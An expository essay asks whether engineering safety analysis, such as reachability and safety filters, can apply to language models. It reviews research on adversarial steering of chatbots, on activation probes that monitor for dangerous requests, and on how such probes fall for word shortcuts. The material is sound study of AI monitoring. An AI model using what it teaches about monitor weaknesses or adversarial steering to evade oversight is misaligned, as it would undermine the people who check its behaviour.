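# Whether safety analysis methods for cyber-physical systems apply to language models

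## Safety analysis of physical machines, and why its use on language models is doubted

Safety analysis is the branch of engineering that studies how a system can cause harm and how to prevent it. Engineers developed most of its methods for cars, aircraft, power stations and chemical plants, whose condition they can describe with physical quantities such as distance, speed and pressure. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead compute with tokens, which are short pieces of text, and activations, which are lists of numbers inside the model, and neither measures anything in the world. Researchers who want to use these methods on language models therefore need to work out how much the methods depend on physical quantities.

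### One car behind another

Most of these machines are cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes that computers control through sensors and actuators. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls such a system safety-critical when its failure would cause loss of life, property damage or other unacceptable damage, for instance to the environment. Adaptive cruise control is a common example, used in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024). A car with this feature holds the speed its driver has set until it approaches a slower car, then brakes to keep a safe distance.

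Suppose the car ahead drives at constant speed. The state of the system then consists of the gap d between the cars, in metres, and the closing speed v, which is how much faster the rear car is going, in metres per second. A system's state is the set of values that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next, so it doesn't matter how the rear car came to be 20 metres behind. The strongest braking the rear car can manage, a, is a property of the car and the road rather than part of the state.

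The failure set, meaning the states that count as a safety violation, is d ≤ 0, where the cars have touched. Under full braking the closing speed falls steadily from v to zero in v/a seconds. Its average over that time is v/2, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a). The rear car can therefore avoid a collision exactly when d is greater than v²/(2a), and these states make up the safe set. (If v is zero or negative, the gap is not shrinking and any positive gap is safe.) With v = 10 m/s and a = 5 m/s², the limit is 10 metres. From a gap of 12 metres, the rear car can stop closing with 2 metres to spare. At 8 metres the cars have not touched, but even under full braking the rear car will hit the one in front about 1.1 seconds later, at a closing speed of about 4.5 m/s.

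Hobbs and colleagues work through the same calculation for a car heading at a wall, with the braking set to 1. Their diagram separates states in which the car has hit the wall, states in which it has not but inevitably will, and safe states. Engineers need the analysis to identify the second group, because a monitor that only measured the distance to the wall would report no violation until it was too late to prevent the collision.

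The example is less simplified than it looks. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, let the car ahead speed up and brake, so their state needs three entries, the speeds of both cars and the distance between them. They also require a margin of 1.8 seconds of driving time, based on the rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. One of their formulas for the required distance contains the squared closing speed divided by twice the difference between the two cars' braking rates. When the car ahead does not brake, that term is again v²/(2a).

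### Hazard analysis and safety modelling

The methods fall into two families. In hazard analysis, people go through a design and look for hazards, conditions of the system that lead to a loss when the surroundings are unfavourable. The methods that matter here are these:

- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take the components one at a time and write down how each can fail and what that does to the whole.
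- In fault tree analysis, they start from one unwanted event, such as a collision, and trace it back through "and" and "or" branches to the combinations of smaller failures that would produce it.
- In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow or quantity in the design and asks what each deviation would cause.
- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts draw the system as a set of control loops and look for unsafe control actions, commands that lead to a hazard in some context because the controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them too long.

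*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) takes as its baseline an STPA of an automatic emergency brake. The STPA lists unsafe control actions, such as giving no brake command, giving one when there is no collision risk, and giving one too late. The list contains no equations, but writing it requires knowing what a brake command does to a car. The paper studies whether ChatGPT can help human analysts with the hazard analysis of brakes and electricity networks, which is a separate question from whether hazard analysis works on a language model.

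Safety modelling needs a description of how the state changes, either equations or a table of possible moves. It includes four methods:

- To build a finite transition model, engineers sort the states into finitely many groups and record which group can follow which, so that a program can check the possible runs.
- Reachability analysis is the computation of the states that can or must lead to the failure set.
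- A barrier function is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set, and the controller may choose only actions that keep it so.
- A runtime monitor with a fallback controller, also known as a safety filter, checks each proposed action while the machine is running and replaces the unsafe ones by those of a more trusted controller.

All four fit the two cars. To build a finite model, one could divide the gap into steps of a metre and the closing speed into steps of a metre per second, and treat each cell of this grid as a single abstract state. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) does something similar for machines with a learned controller, including cruise control. It simulates the system many times, compresses the states, divides them into a grid, and counts the moves between cells. If the system left a cell 200 times under some action and landed in a particular neighbour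 30 times, that move gets the probability 0.15. Grouping states this way loses detail. The cell with gaps from 10 to 11 metres and closing speeds from 10 to 11 m/s contains both safe states (10.9 metres at 10 m/s) and doomed ones (10.1 metres at 10.9 m/s), but the model treats them as the same state.

Reachability analysis keeps the detail, and usually produces a backward reachable tube. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines this as the set of states from which the system will enter the failure set within a given time, whatever the controller does, under the worst disturbance. For the cars, given a long enough horizon, the tube is every state outside the safe set, and one line of school algebra can find it. Harder cases need a computer. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that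 must stay five miles apart, and treats it as a game in which one aircraft tries to keep its distance and the other tries to close it. The standard method computes over a grid of all state variables, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With a hundred grid steps per variable, two variables make ten thousand points and six make a trillion.

Engineers can avoid computing the reachable set if they can find a barrier function. For the cars, h = d − v²/(2a) works. If the rear car brakes with strength b, h changes at the rate v(b/a − 1), which is zero under full braking and negative otherwise. Ames and colleagues allow h to fall, but only at a rate that shrinks as h nears zero. In the simplest version of their condition, h may fall by no more than its own value per second. At 10 m/s and a gap of 20 metres, h is 10 and the car need not brake at all. At 15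 metres it must brake with at least 2.5 m/s², and at 10 metres with the full 5 m/s². The condition restricts which commands the cruise controller may give in each state, but not how it arrives at them.

In the monitor rule given in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the filter predicts the state one time step ahead. If that state is safe, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over. Suppose the cruise controller proposes holding its speed when the gap is 10.5 metres and closing at 10 m/s. A tenth of a second later the gap would be 9.5 metres, which is outside the safe set, so the backup controller takes over and brakes.

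Such systems are in use. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was the pilot, but it could have been a neural network. The filter needs the aircraft's state and the proposed command, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying it does not get harder as the primary controller gets more complicated.

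They are just as clear that a guarantee from any of these methods applies to the model of the machine, and lapses when the real machine differs too much from that model. On an icy road, the braking deceleration a may be 2 m/s² instead of 5. A car travelling at 10 m/s then needs 25 metres to stop, so a correct proof for 10 metres no longer guarantees safety. Still, an engineer can measure how well the car brakes on ice.

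### How a language model generates text

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at each token position. This vector is the layer's activation at that position, which many papers call a hidden state.

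The positions influence one another through an operation called attention. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more its value contributes to the new vector. The activation at the word "brake" can therefore differ between "you must brake" and "you must never brake".

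After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(zᵢ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j, where z is a token's score and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. For example, if the text so far is "The road is" and the vocabulary holds only "wet", "icy" and "closed", with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent at T = 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 per cent at T = 0.5. The program then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Sampling is why the same question can get different answers. The program appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end.

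The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the program stores them in a key-value cache and runs the computation only for the newest position at each step.

The definition of state used for the car also applies to this system. The text so far is a state, and so is the cache together with the newest token, because either one determines the probabilities of everything that can follow, though with random sampling it does not determine which continuation occurs. The activation of one layer at one position is generally not a full state, because later steps also use the rest of the cache. The car's state had only two numbers, while a language model's has far more. Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per activation, and its cache holds 262,144 numbers for every token of the conversation.

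### The doubt

In April 2024 Xie and co-authors, several of whom had worked on *Mosaic*, published *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*. Most checks on language models at the time were run on finished answers, but this paper mainly benchmarks methods that monitor the model while it is still generating the answer. Section 9.1 compares language models with control systems. Text generation also unfolds step by step, and each token changes the situation in which the model picks the next one, much as each touch of the brake changes the car's situation. But Xie and co-authors write that a language model's states "lack direct correspondence to physical entities", and for that reason they call it challenging to apply the safety analysis of cyber-physical systems to language models.

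This objection goes further than an older one about learned controllers, because with a language model the state itself is also opaque. In *Mosaic*, Xie and colleagues judged that fault trees and FMEA are generally not applicable to physical systems with an AI controller, because the AI parts are hard to explain, test samples are few and nobody has a comprehensive model of the whole system. But in those systems only the controller was opaque. A car still had a speed, so one could require it to stay at or below 60 km/h for thirty seconds and score each run by how far the speed stayed under the limit or exceeded it.

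The doubt concerns what the numbers stand for. For the car, the whole failure set was d ≤ 0, which anyone could check with a tape measure. To write a similar condition for a language model that is about to give dangerous advice, someone would have to know which of its activations mean that, and whether they still mean it in the next conversation. The doubt does not rest on size or chance, which are real difficulties but also affect physical systems. Reachability analysis already takes a lot of computation for a machine with a handful of state variables, and the *Mosaic* models use probabilities throughout. The doubt is also not a proof, because the word "direct" leaves room for some indirect correspondence that a researcher might establish by experiment.

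## What it takes for a state to have a fixed meaning

Xie and co-authors spend three sentences on their doubt, in the related-work section of *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs*. Written out as an argument, it runs:

1. The safety analysis methods for cyber-physical systems need states with a well-defined physical meaning.
2. The states of a language model, which are token sequences and activations, have no such meaning.
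3. So the methods do not transfer directly to language models.

They assert premise 2 outright but never quite assert premise 1. They write that cyber-physical systems have states with well-defined physical meanings. This is true, but a method can work on such systems without using that fact, just as engineers can analyse a car without considering its colour.

A program that computes the reachable set for the two cars takes as input a table of which grid cell can follow which and a list of the cells that count as a collision. The table doesn't show that the first number is in metres. If someone renamed the cells at random and changed the list to match, the program would return the same answer under the new names. Engineers use the physical meaning before the program runs, to derive the table from the laws of motion and mark the collision cells, and afterwards, to apply the result to a real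 car.

### Five properties in one phrase

The phrase "well-defined physical meaning" can be read as combining at least five properties. Xie and co-authors do not make this division, and someone else might divide the phrase differently.

- Measurability: someone can read the current value while the system runs, as a radar reads the gap between two cars.
- Fixed meaning: the same value stands for the same fact about the world in every context. Ten metres is the same distance on a motorway and in a car park.
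- A failure set known in advance: before the system runs, engineers can write down which values count as a safety violation, such as d ≤ 0.
- Nearness: values that lie close together stand for similar situations. A gap of 20.1 metres calls for almost the same braking as one of 20 metres.
- Sufficiency: the present values determine what can follow and how likely it is, so nobody needs to know the past. Mathematicians call this the Markov property.

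Physical quantities often have all of these properties, which is probably why a single phrase covers them. But a quantity can have some without the others. The gap without the closing speed has every property except sufficiency, because a gap of 12 metres may be safe at one closing speed and too short to avoid a collision at another. Or suppose that the car's computer rounds the gap and the closing speed, encrypts the pair with a fixed key and passes on only the result. Each encrypted value still stands for one situation and determines what follows, and the values that mean a collision could be written out in a long list. But neighbouring values would stand for unrelated situations, so a grid over them would be useless.

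A language model's state is easier to measure than a car's. Whoever runs the model can read its tokens and activations exactly, with no sensor noise. Outside users don't have this access when a company offers a model only as a service. Xie and co-authors had no access to the activations of OpenAI's GPT models, so on those models they could test only the methods that use the text or the token probabilities.

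The failure set is harder to define. Xie and co-authors define a safe language model as one that does not produce inappropriate or harmful outputs, but they add that what counts as safe depends on the task and that people disagree about what is aggressive. Some failure sets are easy to specify in tokens, such as all texts that contain a certain password, but that set misses texts that spell the password backwards.

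The table gives a judgement of which methods rely on which property.

| Method | Measurability | Fixed meaning | Failure set known in advance | Nearness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | No, people work from the design | Yes, for each quantity and command they discuss | Yes, in words | Only an order of values, for guide words such as "more" | No |
| Finite transition model | Yes, if it comes from recorded runs | For the failure set | Yes | If a grid forms the groups | Yes, for the groups |
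| Reachability analysis | Only to use the result on a running system | For the failure set | Yes | For grids and learned approximations | Yes |
| Barrier function | Yes | For the failure set | Yes | In the usual form, where the function must not jump | Yes |
| Safety filter | Yes | For the failure set | Yes | For a margin against sensor error | Yes, to predict the effect of an action |

Every method needs a failure set, but only hazard analysis needs the individual variables to have a meaning, because people have to discuss them. The other methods only need the condition that defines failure to have a fixed meaning, even if people can't interpret the numbers that go into it.

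An engineer who knows what d and v mean can also write the car's equations of motion. Without such meanings, someone has to find the rule for how the state changes in another way. But a language model's program already is that rule, at least for the text the model generates, and it stays accurate in all conditions, unlike the car's equations, which can become inaccurate on an icy road.

### A verified network with meaningless neurons

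Engineers proved safety properties of an aircraft collision avoidance system even though most of its variables had no known meaning. The system, ACAS Xu, advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft computers had enough memory. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to replace the table.

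In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that these networks give sensible advice. The system takes in seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. It can advise "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). A network scores each option, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of previous advice and time until vertical separation is lost, so its inputs are the other five quantities.

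The network has 300 neurons in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Katz and colleagues don't assign a meaning to any of these 300 neurons' outputs. They define a property as a set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs alone.

Reluplex checks a property by searching for an input that violates it. If we knew which neurons were on or off, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, which a standard algorithm can solve. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by temporarily allowing a mismatch between a neuron's input and output, then correcting it.

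Katz and colleagues demonstrate their program on a network with one input x, two neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that is their sum. The program looks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at zero. Zero is too low for the output, so it raises the output to 0.5, then raises the first neuron's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That neuron's input is still zero, so the program raises it too, which forces x to 0.5 and solves the problem without trying any on/off patterns. In the larger experiments, the program splits the search into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists, barring rounding errors, which the implementation limits but does not rule out.

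Two of the properties require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks tested. Another requires a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and it held on the one network it applied to. A property about distant, much slower intruders held on 41 networks, while the search ran out of time on the other four. That proof took about four and a half days of computing. Two properties failed. The first was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score of the five options when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The second applied to a single network, which should either repeat its previous advice of "weak left" or advise "clear of conflict"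 when the vertical separation is large. Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

Premise 1 is false if it requires every variable to have a physical meaning, because Katz and colleagues needed meanings only for the quantities in the specification.

They also tested whether the advice stays the same for all inputs within a small distance δ of a given input. At two of the five test points, the advice stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. This test assumes that nearby inputs should get the same advice. It would suit text poorly, because changing one token can rightly reverse the answer.

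Each of these results concerns a single piece of advice, so none shows that the aircraft will not collide. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that most verification work on ACAS Xu has this limit, although the system's purpose is to avoid collisions, and verifying that requires analyzing the network and aircraft together over time. They found the early prototype unsafe even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that only flies straight. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports a better outcome, using reachability analysis, for two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X.

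These combined analyses also depend on the physical meaning of the inputs. The aircraft's speed and a turn of 3 degrees per second determine where it will be a second later, and therefore the network's next inputs. Someone who knew only that the inputs were seven numbers could not work out the next ones.

Katz and colleagues could ignore the network's internal activations because its inputs were distances, angles and speeds, which have fixed meanings. A language model offers no such quantities, because its inputs and outputs are only text. Size is another obstacle. Xie and co-authors say most verification techniques of this kind are limited to networks of thousands of neurons.

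### Money in an account

The word "physical" in premise 1 is easier to dismiss, because safety modelling works without trouble on bank balances, which are not physical quantities. A balance is a ledger entry that stands for what the bank owes the customer because the bank, the customer and the courts all treat it that way.

Suppose an account holds £200, rent of £150 is due tomorrow, and a program that pays bills proposes a purchase of £80. The failure set is every balance below zero. The balance and the list of payments due together form a sufficient state if nothing unexpected arrives; the balance alone is insufficient because it omits the rent. The purchase would leave the account at −£30 tomorrow, so a safety filter blocks it but could allow a purchase of £50. The balance minus the payments due serves as a barrier function. Anyone with access can read these numbers, they mean the same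 thing every day, and nearby values such as £100 and £101 describe similar situations.

A convention can fix a meaning if someone enforces it. This matters for language models that act on records whose meanings are fixed this way, such as an agent that shops on a budget. Words also get their meanings by convention, but nobody enforces one meaning per word. For example, "Shoot him when he comes out" could be an order to kill someone or an instruction to a photographer.

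Only a weaker version of premise 1 remains. The four modelling methods need a sufficient state and a failure condition with a fixed meaning, but neither has to be physical.

### Three candidates for the state

For a language model, the token sequence and the key-value cache are each a sufficient state, but a single activation generally is not. The three also differ in size and in what it means for two states to be near each other.

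*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) represents the token sequence as a sliding window. At each step, every token moves along one place, the new token enters at the end, and once the window is full the oldest drops out. This representation does not provide a notion of nearness between texts. The paper notes that tokens cannot move continuously and that a mixture of two tokens is generally not a token. Counting how many tokens differ between two texts does not measure how close they are in meaning. By that count, "take two tablets" is as close to "take twenty tablets" as it is to "take two pills".

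The barrier functions and reachability methods used for cars and aircraft assume a fixed list of variables, but a language model's key-value cache grows with each token. In Llama 2 7B, the cache holds over a billion numbers after 4,096 tokens. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) consider the cache impractical for safety analysis because of this growth.

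A single activation has a fixed size, and we can measure the distance between two activations. Karnik and Bansal use a single activation as a reduced state and call it partially observable, meaning it contains only part of the information that determines the next step.

A model's activations at a single word may not be enough to determine what it does later. Suppose one user writes "The door code is 4817, reply OK" and another writes the same with 2305. The model answers "OK" to both, and its activations at that word may be almost identical. If both users then ask for the code, the correct answers differ, and the model gets the digits from the keys and values stored at earlier positions. Two texts will rarely produce exactly the same activations, so the activations at "OK" could still identify the whole text, but what follows could then depend on tiny differences between them. A sufficient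 state of that sort would be of little use to an engineer, who would have trouble learning the dependence from data or dividing the activations into a sensible grid.

### A language model as a finite Markov chain

A language model with a limited context window is a Markov chain with finitely many states if the token sequence is taken as the state. In a Markov chain, the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any model that generates text token by token, whatever its internal design.

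With a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens, the states are all sequences of 1 to K tokens, so there are V + V² + … + Vᴷ of them. The smallest example Zekri and colleagues give has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain can move from "0" only to "00" or "01". At "011" the window is full, so the first digit drops out and the chain moves to "110" or "111". Every state has two successors, so only 28 of the 196 transition probabilities can be nonzero.

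A small GPT-like model was trained on 40 digits in which each new digit is 0 if the sum of the previous three is even and 1 if it is odd. Giving the model each of the 14 sequences and recording its probabilities produced the complete table.

A reachability analysis of a chain this small can be done by hand. If the model has learned the rule perfectly, 001 leads to 011, 110, 100 and back to 001. The windows 010 and 101 alternate, while 000 and 111 each repeat. If 110 counts as the failure, the four windows in the first cycle all reach it and the other four never do. This analysis is complete and exact, although the digits stand for nothing in the world. If the model samples its tokens, every digit has some probability, so any window can lead to 110, and the analysis gives probabilities of reaching it instead of separating the windows that reach it from those that don't.

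The number of states grows quickly with the size of the vocabulary and the context window. A vocabulary of three tokens and a window of four give 120 states, and a thousand tokens with a window of ten give about 10³⁰. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions for GPT-3 at about 10⁹⁶³². The model's training text had 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so it can have included only a negligible share of these transitions.

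Xie and co-authors named Markov chains among the approaches that are hard to carry over to language models. Six months later, Zekri and colleagues published a proof that a language model has the Markov property exactly, which removes one possible reason for the difficulty. The proof does not change the size of the chain or the meaning of its states.

Grouping states reduces their number, but it can destroy the Markov property. In the example, we could group states by their last digit. Both 001 and 011 end in 1, but the first leads to another 1 and the second to a 0, so the last digit does not determine what comes next.

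Zekri and colleagues also prove that the prompt's effect on the chain's state probabilities eventually fades. After n steps, the probability of being in any state differs from its long-run value by at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where ε is the smallest probability of moving from one full window to another in K steps. Their toy model took about 300 steps to converge at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

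The bound is not useful in practice for a large model. GPT-3 has more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ possible full windows, and the probabilities of reaching them add up to one, so ε must be below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰. Zekri and colleagues use 10⁻⁶ when they plot the bound for larger models, but with the true value, the bound would stay close to 1 for any conversation that could take place.

### Meanings as classes of sentences

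The Markov chain describes a model that generates text without interruption. In a chatbot, a user keeps adding text and may be trying to steer the model into a harmful state. Soatto and colleagues ask which states such a user can make the model reach. They consider only meaningful states, since most token sequences are gibberish, which requires a definition of meaning.

Their definition of meaning starts with a function φ that sorts complete sentences into finitely many classes. Two sentences are equivalent if φ puts them in the same class, and a meaning is an equivalence class of sentences. Two sentences can therefore have the same meaning even if they have no words in common. If φ only separates toxic sentences from non-toxic ones, there are exactly two meanings.

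Under this definition, a complete sentence has a fixed meaning, but only relative to φ. Soatto and colleagues argue that φ cannot come from text alone. A robot that sees what looks like a chair can check by sitting on it, but a reader who takes a sentence to be an insult has no comparable test. In practice, φ comes from people who label sentences, and two of them may label the same sentence in opposite ways.

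The definition also leaves out unfinished sentences, which have at most a provisional meaning. One can get this meaning by treating the sentence as if it ended there, or by estimating how it is likely to end. A monitor meant to stop a harmful answer before it is complete has only unfinished sentences, so it depends on such estimates or on other evidence, such as the activations.

Three more definitions lead up to the result. A sentence is meaningful if someone could assemble it from pieces of text found on the internet. A model is well-trained if, for some threshold θ above zero, every sentence it produces with probability at least θ is meaningful. Read literally, this is a weak requirement, because with a high enough θ there may be no such sentences. A model is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce that sentence with probability close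 to 1 in finitely many steps.

For conversations, Soatto and colleagues use a simplified model in which the chatbot and the user take turns adding one token each. They call the last ℓ tokens controllable if the user can produce any chosen ending of that length from any starting context. Their first theorem gives a necessary condition, which is that whatever the last ℓ − 2 tokens of the context are, the user can obtain every possible next token by some choice of the earlier ones. Their second theorem gives a sufficient condition, which is that changing the token at a particular position, while all the others stay the same, produces each possible next token exactly once. The user can then work backwards from the reply they want to the token they have to type. The written proof covers a window of six tokens with ℓ = 4 and leaves the general case to the reader.

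The odd-and-even model satisfies the sufficient condition. If two of the three digits stay the same, changing the third always changes the next digit, so a user who supplies every second digit can control the digits in between. A real language model almost certainly does not satisfy the condition, because the most likely token after "The capital of France is" will be "Paris" for nearly any choice of one word before that phrase.

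To conclude that chatbots are controllable, Soatto and colleagues therefore have to postulate that, between meanings, a well-trained model's step from one state to the next is effectively a one-to-one correspondence, so that for any target meaning a user can find a prompt that leads to it. They call this "the most fragile element" of their analysis, and say that testing it would take experiments on a scale that was not feasible. The argument also has a gap, because the second theorem requires a one-to-one correspondence between single tokens at a given position, and a one-to-one correspondence between the meanings of whole sentences does not imply that.

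If the conclusion is right, reachability analysis finds no safe set for a chatbot that has no means of its own to resist the user. With toxic sentences as the failure set and the user as the worst-case disturbance, the user can force a failure from every state. Soatto and colleagues are more hopeful and give the chatbot a control input of its own, such as an added instruction to be nice. The control should keep the user from reaching a toxic sentence for as long as possible while changing harmless answers as little as possible, a task they compare to steering a robot around obstacles. They formulate this as an optimisation problem but expect no tractable solution for current models without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

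Their experiments test the narrower question of whether a language model can itself serve as φ. They gave models two answers to a question and asked which one people had preferred. On a dataset about harmlessness, LLaMA-7B, a model trained only to predict text, was right 51.6 per cent of the time. Always giving the same answer would have scored 51.7 per cent, and a model trained specifically on such judgements scored 72.0 per cent. On a sample of that dataset, a version of GPT-3 with further training scored 60.5 per cent with two examples in the prompt and 64.5 per cent with sixteen. The results also varied widely with the choice of examples.

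The labels were far from unanimous. Soatto and colleagues measured how evenly people's votes split between the two options in four collections of answers from online forums, on a scale from 0 bits (full agreement) to 1 bit (an even split). The averages were between 0.77 and 0.85 bits. A vote of about 76 to 24 gives 0.8. People were voting on which answer was better, not on toxicity, where they may agree more. But if they disagree as much about what is harmful, the boundary of the failure set will depend on whom the developers ask.

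## Whether a model's activations can be given a meaning

The second premise of Xie and co-authors' argument is that a language model's states have no well-defined physical meaning. This is close to true for single entries of an activation, because, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes, individual neurons often encode several unrelated concepts. But a failure condition can combine thousands of entries, and only the condition as a whole needs a fixed meaning. The premise therefore rules out the modelling methods only if no combination of activations reliably represents a fact such as "this request is dangerous".

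### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a text's label, such as "attack" or "harmless", from a language model's activations. They run labeled texts through the language model and record the activations at one layer. The simplest probe multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights and b until the scores are close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless texts.

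Suppose an activation has only two entries, 2 and −1, and training produced the weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −1. Then s = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the score is about 0.82. If the operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.5, the probe raises an alarm.

Probes need little extra computation because the language model computes the activations anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that the company now runs on public versions of Gemini. The best probes made about as few errors as a language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8 per cent of requests with the least certain scores to a language model reduced the errors further, though the error bars are wide.

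High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels. It does not show that the language model uses this information, that the probe will be accurate on other kinds of text, or which feature of the text the probe detects. If the word "ignite" appeared in every dangerous request in the data and in no others, a probe that detected only this word would get a perfect score.

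### Physical danger in harmless words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for shortcuts of this kind in *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*. They separated openly harmful instructions to household robots, such as "ignite the curtain", from harmlessly worded instructions with harmful results, such as "microwave an egg". They call the two kinds textual and physical jailbreaks, although a jailbreak usually means a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training. They studied Phi-3.5-mini, SmolLM2-1.7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

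With the Qwen models, the probe correctly classified 86.2 to 87.7 per cent of 600 tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark, half of which were unsafe. But a classifier that used only which words each instruction contained, without any language model, reached 79.8 per cent, so much of the probe's score could come from vocabulary.

They then built a benchmark in which no single word is enough to tell whether an instruction is safe. It combines 48 objects with 38 places to put them, and a combination counts as unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place together cause harm, such as fire or electrical damage. For example, a metal fork is unsafe in a microwave but not in a drawer. Every object and every place occurs in both safe and unsafe combinations. Wang and colleagues varied the sentences to turn 650 combinations into 10,000 instructions, and set aside a fixed sample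 of 2,000 for comparing the probe with other systems.

The classifiers were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe instruction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The word-based classifier scored 0.497, about the same as guessing, which gives 0.5. A probe on layer 25 of the smallest Qwen model scored 0.905, but a control probe trained on labels unrelated to physics scored 0.735, because it could memorise which combination had which label.

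In a stricter test, no combination appeared in both the training and the test data. The probe scored 0.718 and the control 0.398. The control fell below 0.5 because of the balancing. If an unsafe combination with a fork is missing from the training data, more of the remaining fork examples are safe than unsafe, so a classifier that relies on single words tends to label the missing combination safe.

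The activations therefore contain some information about how objects and places interact, which counts against the second premise. But the probe extracts it poorly. On the 2,000 comparison instructions, it flagged 34.9 per cent of the safe ones and missed 31.0 per cent of the unsafe ones. Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, asked directly whether each instruction was safe, missed at most 13.4 per cent of the unsafe ones but flagged 71 to 89 per cent of the safe ones. The probe's result may also slightly overstate its accuracy, because Wang and colleagues chose layer 25 using the easier test.

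Their study also shows how the name of a probe can mislead. On SafeAgentBench, they trained a probe to separate safe tasks from openly harmful ones only. With the smallest Qwen model, it detected 89.4 per cent of the openly harmful tasks but 19.8 per cent of the physically dangerous ones, and with the larger models it never detected more than 32.6 per cent of the latter. An engineer who had tested this probe only on openly harmful tasks might have called its output "danger", when it mostly measured dangerous wording. (Wang and colleagues sorted the unsafe tasks into the two kinds with a list of 25 keywords, so some of this gap may come from the sorting.)

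### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses some piece of information by changing its activations and seeing whether the output changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) does this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the method calculates how a small change in the activation would affect the model's scores for every token, at the current position and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. This gives each token a direction in the space of activations. The lens then lists the tokens whose directions best match a given activation. The method needs no labelled texts.

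For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this type, such swaps made the answer matching the swapped-in word the most probable in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is better evidence of meaning than a probe's accuracy, because the answer depended on the part of the activation that the lens decoded.

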